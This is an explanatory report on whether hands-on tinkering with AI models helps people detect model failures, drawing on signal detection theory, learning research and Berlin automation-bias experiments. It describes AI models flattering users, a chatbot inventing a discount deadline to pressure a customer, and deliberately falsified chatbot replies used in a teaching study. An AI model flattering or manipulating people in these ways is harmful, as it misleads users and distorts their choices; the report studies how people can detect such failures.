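# Does hands-on tinkering with AI models make people better at spotting their failures?

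## What tinkering is, and how detection of failures is measured

Tinkering with an AI model means changing or probing it to see how it responds, rather than just using it. Asking a chatbot for a bread recipe is ordinary use, but asking for the same recipe in five different ways to see whether the amount of salt changes is tinkering. Tinkering also includes training the model further on one's own examples and studying its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. This report mostly concerns large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. They can fail in ways that are easy to miss, such as inventing facts, flattering users, or manipulating their choices.

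Many people believe that tinkering makes a person better at noticing these failures. The belief matters for teaching because it suggests that AI literacy (knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, with the skill to use and judge them) comes more from practice than from lectures. It also matters for the debate over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. If tinkering builds judgment, wider access to these models might help more people develop it. The belief is hard to test, though, because "experimenting with AI" can mean very different activities, and because a person who distrusts every answer will catch many bad ones without any skill.

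### Levels of contact with a model

| Level | What the person can change | What the person can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The request, as the task demands | One answer at a time |
| Probing with prompts | Wording, premises, stated opinions, number of tries | How the answers shift from one version of a question to the next |
| Settings and system prompts | Standing instructions, the randomness of word choice, the amount of reasoning before an answer | The same shifts, plus (on some services) the probability the model gave to each word |
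| Fine-tuning | The examples in a further round of training, and through them the weights | Behaviour before and after |
| Inspecting or editing weights | The weights and the model's internal activity, directly | The values the model computes on its way to an answer, and how a small change in each weight would alter the output |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour.

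Researchers who write about access tend to use a coarser scale of black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines these levels for outside experts who test models before release. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, the tester can also control how the model picks its next word, see the probabilities, and fine-tune the model on their own data. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect all of the model's internals and change the formula that measures its error during training.

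The meanings of these labels vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, describes the typical grey-box investigator as a company that deploys somebody else's model. The company can read the system prompts, logs and records of the model's tool use, but has no access to the weights or training data. So a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model through a paid service and an office manager who writes the instructions for a help-desk bot might both have "grey-box access" but have seen quite different things. The activities in the table are a safer guide than the labels to what a person could have learned.

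Deeper access to a model also doesn't guarantee a deeper understanding of it. According to *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025), an open-weight release includes the weights and a documented architecture but no training data, so someone who downloads the model still can't look up what it learned from. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the networks as so complicated that even people who have the internal information find it hard to use. Someone who uploads a file of examples to a fine-tuning service may well learn less about how the model behaves than someone who spends an evening rephrasing questions to it.

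### Three failures and the evidence they leave

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a lawyer asks for a precedent and gets a case name, a court and a year for a case that doesn't exist. Anyone can catch this error by checking the citation against a legal database. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on reliance on AI in legal work, points out that catching an error this way depends largely on the error being in the text. If the model leaves out a controlling case, the only way to find it is to redo the research.

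Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when that is not warranted. For example, a user pastes in a plan for a business that has no paying customers and mentions having quit a job for it, and the model praises the plan. The user can't look up whether the praise is deserved, because it is an opinion, and for all they know it's correct. Comparing it with the model's verdict on the same plan presented as a rival's would expose the flattery. A tinkerer can make that comparison in a minute by opening a new conversation and changing the framing. An ordinary user has only the one answer and their own opinion of the plan, which they presumably didn't trust, since they asked the model.

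Manipulation is influencing a person's beliefs or choices by deceptive or exploitative means. Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to close sales, and the chatbot tells a hesitant customer that a discount ends tonight when it doesn't. The customer can check the deadline tomorrow, after buying, but can't read the shop's instruction in the system prompt. A chatbot can also manipulate without saying anything false, for example by repeatedly bringing up a customer's loneliness. The evidence is then in the pattern over many messages, or in a mismatch between what the customer came for and what the chatbot keeps steering toward.

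This is one reason to be careful about applying results about one failure to another. The habit of looking up citations helps people catch hallucinated cases but doesn't keep them from being swayed by a model's praise.

### Telling skill from suspicion

Suppose a person reads a batch of a model's answers and flags the ones that seem wrong. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers the person flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct answers they flag. A low H means over-reliance (accepting wrong output), and a high F means under-reliance (rejecting correct output).

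H alone is a poor measure of skill, since anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, uses both rates to separate ability from readiness to flag. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who check AI output. The theory assumes that every answer seems wrong to the reader to some degree. Wrong answers seem more wrong on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so the reader has to choose a cutoff for flagging. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups. Response bias, written c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between those averages.

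d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 16% is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell wrong from right. A positive c means the reader is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means they flag readily.

Suppose reader A flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, while reader B flags 90% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones. Reader A's d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and c is about 0.5. Reader B's d′ is 1.28 − 0.52, or about 0.8, and c is about −0.9. Reader B catches far more errors but is much worse at telling them apart from good answers. If reader B flagged only 10% of right answers, as reader A does, with d′ unchanged, B would catch about 30% of the wrong ones, half of what reader A catches.

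If a study showed people only wrong answers, reader B would get the top score. Any lesson that merely made people warier would also raise scores. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) attributes such increased wariness to some earlier training on synthetic images.

Asking people whether they noticed anything doesn't solve the problem. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which people judged the lengths of two lines while an unexpected red line appeared off to the side. Afterwards, 28.6% denied having noticed anything unusual. When made to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% of these people were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so their denials partly reflected caution. The experiments had nothing to do with AI, but answers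 to a survey asking users whether they have ever noticed a chatbot making things up will also depend on both what users perceived and how willing they are to report it.

The method has several weaknesses. The simple formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. If a person catches every planted error, H is 100% and z is infinite, so Nartker and colleagues use the usual fix of adding half a count to every cell before calculating. With only a handful of planted errors per person, that fix can change the result considerably. Someone also has to decide which answers are wrong. This is easy for a false date. Langer and colleagues argue that the approach extends to unfair outputs if the researcher first chooses a standard of fairness. Flattery needs a similar choice about how much praise the work deserved.

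### When errors are rare

If reader A checks 1,000 answers, of which 30 are wrong, they will catch 18 of the wrong ones and also flag 97 of the 970 right ones. Only about one in six of their 115 flags will be correct. Reader B would raise 706 flags to catch 27 errors. If half of the 1,000 answers were wrong, 86% of reader A's flags would be correct, with the same d′. Experimenters include many errors so that they have enough to count, so a reader who scores respectably in the laboratory can still waste a lot of time checking correct answers in everyday work.

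The best current models get roughly thirty in a thousand easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try (an error rate of 2.2% to 4.4%). A stricter score requires sixteen correct answers in a row, four for each of the four variants, and the five models averaged 85.8% on it.

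These error rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People who tried the original question in each family without tools got 90.8% right, so the questions aren't trivial for them either. A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its close variants. Among the top 12 models, most of the families with any failure had it in just one of the four questions. A tinkerer who tries one phrasing, gets a right answer and moves on has therefore learned rather little about whether the model would fail on similar questions.

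Repeating the question can be even less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's model and the top scorer, got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so when it was wrong, it was nearly always wrong every time. Changing a setting sometimes had more effect. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the sixteen-in-a-row score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.1% to 80.5%, but the setting made no real difference for Gemini 4 Neon.

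Kelly and colleagues found some expression of doubt, or an alternative answer, in 39% of the failures they examined from Anthropic's models, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. They didn't count hedges in correct answers, so it's unclear whether a hedge is a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

Readers also behave differently when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) revisited an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance. When cancerous cells were common, they missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. Majority voting increased the misses at 10%, because it amplifies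 errors that most people make. So if reader A's 60% hit rate came from a test where half the answers were wrong, it would probably be lower when only 3% are wrong.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the real work but raised it to 50% in the images that came with feedback. Misses fell, and the balance of errors moved toward false alarms. Someone who looks for a model's failures sees a similarly high share of them, so they might well have a lower threshold for calling something a failure when they return to ordinary use. That would change c, and could do so without changing d′.

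People also miss some errors because they have reasonably decided that checking isn't worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on measuring the time that AI saves, includes a worked case, written for an AI reviewer, in which looking up one line of a financial brief takes 3 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. In this case, checking every line is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 4.5%. A person who accepts the output of a very reliable model without checking it may be making the same calculation, but on a test that counts only misses, this will look like an inability to spot errors.

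### Noticing, resisting and recognising

A person can notice a failure and be swayed by it anyway. The user with the business plan may know that chatbots flatter and still come away more confident. At work, a person may also notice a failure but be unable to fix it, like a clerk who spots a wrong figure but has no authority to change it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitoring an AI system from intervening in it, and argue that intervention requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act.

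People can also reject bad advice without having detected that it is bad. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to judging news headlines. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's first answer, people rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right, so mostly they were sticking with their first answer. If each rejection is counted as a flag, d′ is about 0.4, well below even reader B's.

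Beliefs can also shift without any gain in skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI left people believing fewer false claims, but no better in the long run at identifying them on their own.

Recognising that a machine wrote something is a separate ability from spotting its errors, but the two are easy to confuse because researchers measure both with the same statistic, d′. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses it to measure how well judges tell human answers from AI-generated ones. The human judges beat chance, but GPT-5 did better. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people identify which of their online teammates are AI, and compares their scores with their AI literacy. In both papers, the score depends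 only on whether people identify the source correctly, so attributing a model's paragraph to AI counts as a hit even if the paragraph contains no errors.

Studies of AI training and experience differ in which of these abilities they measure, but they often use the same label, literacy or discernment. Someone who has read chatbot prose for a long time might become very good at recognising it, yet could still accept a false date in a paragraph they know a chatbot wrote.

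## Why practice might sharpen judgment, and why it might dull it

It seems plausible that tinkering helps, because someone who has watched a model fail many times should know what failure looks like. Theories of learning give this some support. Research on autopilots, alarms and other automation gives reasons to doubt it, partly because a person can watch a machine fail many times without finding out that it failed.

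### Making things and getting them wrong

Constructionism is the theory that people learn especially well when they are consciously making something public, such as a sandcastle or a theory of the universe. In *Situating Constructionism*, Papert and Harel (1991) base it on the view that learners build knowledge for themselves rather than receiving it ready-made. Their weak claim is that learning by making things suits some people better than ordinary schooling does, and their strong claim is that it is better for everyone.

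The strongest evidence in their essay comes from Harel's doctoral research, in which children spent an hour a day, for months, making educational software. Making software about fractions helped the children benefit more from their teacher's lessons on fractions. They still had those lessons, so the result doesn't show that making things can replace instruction. The children also improved at fractions, the subject of their software. Similarly, someone who builds a chatbot for bread recipes might learn a good deal about bread without getting better at spotting the chatbot's failures.

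Constructionism therefore supports tinkering only if the work exposes how models fail. Training a model may do that. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) reports a pilot study in which students who trained a language model moved toward explaining its behaviour by its training data. But a person can know that a model's dates come from patterns in its training text and still not know whether a particular date is right. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Druga and Ko in which children who trained their own models became more sceptical of what devices can do. That scepticism would lower c, the threshold for judging an answer wrong, but might not change d′, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

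Education researchers use the term "productive failure" for letting learners attempt a problem, and usually get it wrong, before anyone explains it. The failed attempt shows learners what they don't know, so the explanation answers a question they already have. A teacher applying this to AI would let students rely on an invented citation before explaining why models produce them. But students who copy an invented citation think the work went well, whereas students who fail at a maths problem usually notice they are stuck. Somebody therefore has to tell students that the citation is false before they can learn from the failure.

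### Small doses of manipulation

In 1961 the persuasion researcher William McGuire proposed inoculation theory, which holds that people resist an argument better if they have already met a weakened form of it, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Meeting the weakened argument makes people realise that someone could change their mind and leads them to work out replies in advance. In active inoculation, people produce the manipulative material themselves. Players of the Bad News game, for example, create misinformation using common techniques, on the idea that someone who has used a trick will recognise it when others use it. A tinkerer who instructs a chatbot to flatter customers, or to invent a deadline for a discount, is doing something similar.

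*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) argues that AI literacy requires this kind of direct exposure to failures. In this account, learners start out enthusiastic, become disillusioned when a failure has consequences for them, and then learn to judge, task by task, whether to accept an answer, verify it or pass it to a human expert. The central claim is that being told about hallucinations can't replace being fooled by one. Komissarov bases this on McGuire's finding that practice in rebutting attacks on a belief protects it better than supporting arguments do.

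The paper illustrates its argument but has no data that could test it. The illustrations come from an online programming course with 57 students, which had no control group and no validated measure of trust. The course assessed students on building software, not on spotting false answers. Komissarov, who taught the course, relies on informal observations and acknowledges a possible bias toward noticing cases that fit the theory. In one of the two anecdotes, a model praised a student's statistical method but missed a fundamental error that a classmate spotted immediately. From then on, the student always asked the model what was wrong with an approach before asking it for approval. This habit is sensible, but a model that praises on request may well also find fault on request, in sound methods as well as bad ones.

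The vaccine analogy is also imperfect, as Komissarov partly acknowledges. Classical inoculation protects a belief a person already holds, so it succeeds when the person resists every attack on that belief. Because a chatbot's answers are mostly right, someone who resisted all of them would mostly be wrong.

### What a believable false answer teaches

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because he was spreading the infection with his hands.

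Hogarth calls this a wicked learning environment, one where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can connect it directly to their judgments. Hogarth and colleagues refine the distinction by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they learned. Intuitions can be reliable only if the two settings match, apart from random noise.

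People who use a chatbot every day often get no sign that a believable answer was false. Suppose a model gives someone 1,000 answers, of which 30 are false, and only 10 of those are absurd enough to notice. The person concludes that the model is wrong 1% of the time and that its errors look absurd, when it is actually wrong 3% of the time and two-thirds of its errors are believable. More experience doesn't correct this. The next 1,000 answers will seem to confirm both conclusions, because the person will keep missing the believable errors.

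Some probes repeat the physician's mistake by producing the symptom they are meant to detect. A person who doubts an answer might ask the model whether it is sure and take an apology as proof of an error, but a sycophantic model may apologise for a correct answer too. Flattery can even make a worse exchange seem better. Komissarov cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found that users gave higher ratings to exchanges with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

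People who tinker with a model can ask about things they already know, such as their own street, their job or a document they wrote, and see at once whether the answer is right. But people mostly consult a model about things they don't know. A cardiologist who tests a chatbot on cardiology may become good at spotting its mistakes about hearts but still accept a wrong answer about taxes.

Lessons with planted errors can have a similar mismatch. Ozturk and colleagues planted errors in a platform on which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 designed their own chatbots. A separate model graded each design for clarity, coherence and how specific its rules were. If any grade was low, the platform rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it stayed fluent but became materially wrong. The rewriting stopped once no grade was low, and nothing on the screen revealed the mechanism. In the full version, students could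 look for the errors by having another model fact-check a reply. But a student who worked out the pattern could conclude that clear instructions prevent false answers, which they don't reliably do in an ordinary chatbot.

Good feedback isn't enough if there is no pattern to learn. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) concludes that judging someone's intuition requires asking how predictable their environment is and whether they had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise treat a predictable task and immediate, accurate feedback as necessary. Kelly and colleagues found only a weak link between failures on close variants of a question, which suggests that failures may be hard to predict. There may still be patterns in the wording of false answers, or in the subjects where they cluster.

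### How trust grows and breaks

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole.

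The finer measures matter for catching errors. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time about grammar and 81% of the time about legal citations, and a user who asks equally often about each expects it to be right 90% of the time on both. That expectation is accurate on average but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. The user can raise d′ only by trusting some answers more than others.

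Mostly correct output raises trust. Lee and See describe a loop in which relying on a system lets people see it work, which increases their trust. They may then monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In one study Lee and See review, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Distrust also reinforces itself, since people who distrust a system don't use it and so never see it work well.

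Tinkering might interrupt this loop. Lee and See note that people sometimes knowingly accept worse performance from a system in order to learn how it behaves. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) say such experimentation arguably helps people gauge a system's competence, but that people are notoriously poor at judging it. They also warn against inferring behaviour from trust, because people sometimes report high trust and then do the task by hand, or report low trust and rely on the system anyway when they are busy.

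A single visible error can also cause a sharp loss of trust. The perfect automation schema is a tendency to see automation as infallible, and early research found that people with a stronger schema lost more trust after errors. Later work, described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), divided the schema into high expectations and all-or-none beliefs, which were only weakly related. Only all-or-none beliefs (one questionnaire item reads, "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken") predicted a loss of trust after errors. A person can apparently expect a lot from a machine and still trust it after a mistake, provided they don't think one mistake makes it useless.

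Tinkering might weaken all-or-none beliefs, since anyone who tries a few dozen prompts is likely to see a model fail at one task and succeed at another. But a newcomer who runs into a bad error in the first week may stop. Hogarth and colleagues list this "hot stove" effect among their examples. People avoid whatever hurt them, so they never get the experience that would correct their first impression.

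### Feeling that one understands

Practice can also make people feel more knowledgeable than they are. Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, work. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated their understanding lower after producing explanations. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

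*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible cause, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to pair it with a phone. Tinkering with prompts for AI models teaches people a lot about operating them. A person who can reliably get a chatbot to write in the right tone may feel that they know how it works, and can therefore predict when it will invent things.

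Chatbots can add to the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may mistake a shallow explanation from an outside source for a deep one, and that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to get. When a tinkerer asks a model why it made a mistake, it will usually give a fluent reason, whether or not that reason is true.

Changing a model can also give people an unwarranted sense of control. Someone who rewords a prompt and gets a better answer may credit the rewording, when the old prompt might have done as well on a second try. Building a chatbot may also change the standard people judge it by. Some of the 10- to 13-year-olds in Ozturk and colleagues' study deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because a chatbot does what its maker built it to do. That standard is coherent,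 but it has little to do with whether the answers are true.

In Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, writing an explanation exposed the gap, which suggests a partial remedy. Tinkerers who write down what they expect a model to do before they run it will at least find out when they were wrong.

### Four predictions

The table starts with reader A's scores and shows how each possible effect of practice might change them. The sizes of the changes are illustrative.

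| Effect of practice | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Better discrimination | 72% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| More suspicion only | 78% | 22% | 1.5 | 0 |
| More confidence in the model only | 41% | 4% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gains limited to the failure practised | 72% on that failure, 60% on others | 5% when checking for that failure, 10% otherwise | 2.2 on that failure, 1.5 on others | 0.5 |

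Constructionism and productive failure predict that tinkering improves discrimination. Hogarth's account predicts the same when tinkerers get prompt, accurate feedback. All-or-none beliefs and the hot stove effect would instead make people more suspicious, as would any inoculation that works mainly by alarming them. In the table, greater suspicion catches more errors than better discrimination does, but also produces over four times as many false alarms.

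Seeing mostly correct output should make people trust the model more, so they flag fewer outputs, whether right or wrong. The illusion of understanding should make people more confident in themselves, but it needn't change what they flag. A study that measures AI literacy by asking people to rate their own skill would record that added confidence as an improvement.

Researchers also disagree about how far any gain from practice carries over to other tasks. Hogarth and colleagues mention Thorndike's 1903 theory that learning transfers between settings to the extent that they share identical elements. Checking a citation and discounting praise share very few, so the theory implies that practising one would help little with the other. Komissarov cites a more hopeful meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, in which inoculation also protected people against arguments the treatment hadn't mentioned.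 To find out which holds for AI, researchers would have to test people on failures they hadn't practised spotting. They would also have to wait a few weeks before testing, because according to Komissarov, inoculation against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a booster.

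## Laboratory experiments with failing automation

The idea that warnings can't replace first-hand experience of failure predates chatbots, and psychologists who study automation have tested it. In their experiments, everyone is told that a machine can fail, but only some people see it fail before the test. The experimenters plant the failures, so participants encounter them without tinkering. The experiments therefore isolate one part of tinkering, exposure to failures. The experimenters can measure its effects closely because they know which outputs are wrong and log every check a person makes.

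Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants. Automation bias means making errors by deferring to an automated aid. These can be omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, or commission errors, where a person acts on the aid's wrong recommendation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list the risks in a contract. They make an omission error if they sign without noticing a penalty clause the chatbot left out, and a commission error if they rely on a wrong cancellation deadline it gave them.

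### A spacecraft that mostly runs itself

The experiments closest to this report's question come from Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. They use AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, in which five subsystems keep oxygen, cabin pressure, temperature and so on within a target range. Now and then a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor breaks. A diagnostic aid called AFIRA helps the operator deal with these faults, which normally goes as follows:

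1. An alarm comes on, and AFIRA displays a diagnosis and a list of recommended actions.
2. The operator clicks an icon to confirm having seen the alarm.
3. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last four minutes. Each reading disappears after 10 seconds.
4. The operator sends a repair order and controls the faulty subsystem by hand while the repair takes place, which takes 60 seconds.
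5. If the diagnosis was right, the fault disappears. If it was wrong, the fault remains, and the operator has to find the real cause.

AFIRA can fail by giving no alarm when there is a fault, or by giving an alarm with the wrong diagnosis. The operator can catch either failure, because the readings don't depend on AFIRA. But the operator also has to write down one of the readings every minute and click an icon whenever it appears, so checking takes attention away from those tasks.

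Participants learn to find and fix faults by hand before they use the aid, so when they accept a wrong diagnosis, it is rarely because they lack the knowledge to spot the error.

### Warned, or warned and shown

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on this task and excluded one from the analysis for ignoring the instructions. The experimenters told all the students that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. The students then practised on ten faults. AFIRA handled all ten correctly for half of the students, but gave the other half no alarm for two of the faults. The students recorded the faults they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how well they had done, so they learned of any faults they had missed.

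In the test, the students worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. AFIRA diagnosed the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| What the students did in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
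| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The difference at the first missed alarm is very large, but its exact size is very uncertain because the groups were small. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 people in the first group and 2 of 11 in the second. Chance would rarely produce such a gap (p < 0.01), but the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97% in the first group and from 2% to 52% in the second.

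The gap between the groups had disappeared by the second missed alarm. Bahner and colleagues take this as further evidence that people learn directly from experiencing failures, since the group that had only been warned about them had by then experienced one too. The second fault might also have been easier to notice, although the group that had experienced failures in training did no better on it than on the first. If the researchers' interpretation is right, people learned about as much from one failure during real work as from two in training. The training still mattered, because most people without it had to miss a fault on the spacecraft before they learned the same lesson.

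The wrong diagnosis misled 74% of the students, split almost equally between the groups. By then, however, everyone had met two missed alarms in the test itself, which weakens the comparison. The first nine faults allow a cleaner comparison because the warned-only group had not yet seen AFIRA fail. On those faults, both groups checked about 60% of the relevant readings on average. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had been checking 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Checking diagnoses did protect students, but meeting missed alarms before the test hadn't made them check more.

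### Protection against one kind of failure

Bahner and colleagues designed their experiment as the counterpart of one that Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had reported in 2006. In the earlier experiment, students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning. But they didn't check the readings any more often when there was no alarm. The two experiments suggest that people become more careful about the kind of failure they have met, but not about the other kind.

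A later experiment with 45 people on a simulated process-control task supports the same conclusion. The participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses or prone to missing faults. A week later, they faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The groups also trusted the aid to different degrees after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

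This narrow protection is partly reasonable. In Bahner and colleagues' training, AFIRA's alarms failed twice in ten faults but its diagnoses never failed, so students who kept trusting the diagnoses had drawn the correct conclusion from what they had seen. The researchers consider this ability to separate the two functions desirable, and it corresponds to what Lee and See call specificity. But people learned only about the weaknesses included in the training, so the researchers recommend that training include failures of every function the operator relies on.

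Not all earlier work agrees. Bahner and colleagues cite an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which distrust did spread from one function of a system to another. This may not mean better protection, because some of the distrust could be plain suspicion, which would lower c without raising d′.

A person tinkering with a chatbot might ask for legal citations and find that some are invented. The Berlin results suggest that this person will check citations more carefully but won't necessarily look for a case the chatbot left out. Looking for omissions is a different habit, like that of operators who check their readings when there is no alarm.

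It is less clear how people divide a chatbot into functions. AFIRA's alarms and diagnoses were easy to tell apart, but a chatbot gives facts, opinions and summaries in the same window and tone. After a wrong answer about law, a person might treat all of these as one function and become careful about everything, or divide them by subject and become careful only about law. These experiments can't show which is more common.

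### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that checking often isn't enough to prevent automation bias. Their first experiment divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout, and the other three used different versions of an aid called AFIRA. The first version gave only a diagnosis, the second also listed recommended actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the student approved. The experimenters told everyone with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before sending a repair order.

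AFIRA, the diagnostic aid, diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The wrong diagnosis misled 42.9% of the first aided group, 50% of the second and 35.7% of the third, differences that could be due to chance. The group without an aid did much better on this fault, with 13 of its 14 students diagnosing it correctly.

On the other faults, which AFIRA diagnosed correctly, students with an aid were right about 100% of the time, compared with about 91% for those working by hand. Across all 19 faults, including the one AFIRA got wrong, the aided students were right about 98% of the time and the others about 91%. An employer who measured only overall accuracy would have good reason to provide the aid and might never notice the problem.

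The aided students rejected almost no correct diagnoses, so those who caught the error weren't rejecting everything. If they rejected 1% of correct diagnoses (an illustrative figure) and 57% of wrong ones, their d′ would be about 2.5 and their c about 1.1. They could tell right from wrong diagnoses rather well but were very reluctant to call one wrong. The estimate is rough because each student saw only one wrong diagnosis.

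Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Manzey and colleagues compared how long students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, students who would later catch its error took about as long as those who would miss it. When the readings contradicted the aid, only the students who caught the error slowed down. Misled students apparently still checked the readings but no longer took in what they saw, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

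A click shows only that a reading was on the screen, so Manzey and colleagues tested students' recall in a second experiment. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six hadn't opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted AFIRA's diagnosis, when the flow was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, but he could give no clear reason for following the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

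Something similar could happen to a person who opens every source a chatbot cites. They might see that a page exists and has roughly the right title, and remember it as supporting the chatbot's claim when it says the opposite. A log of the links they opened would make them look careful. Writing down what the source says before going back to the chatbot's answer might help, since they would at least have to pay attention to the source, but the Berlin experiments didn't test this.

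### One early failure and twenty successes

The second experiment also examined how good and bad experiences with the aid affect people over time. It included 88 engineering students in four groups of 22, all using the version of AFIRA that carried out repairs once the student approved. Every student received a wrong diagnosis at the end. The groups differed in whether they had also received one at the start and in how many correct diagnoses came in between. To keep students from guessing when the session would end, the experimenters told them all to expect five half-hour blocks, but it stopped after one or four.

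| Wrong diagnosis at the start | Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, the final wrong diagnosis misled 20.4% of the students who had not seen AFIRA fail and 4.5% of those who had. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been under the same test if one more student who had seen AFIRA fail had followed the wrong diagnosis.

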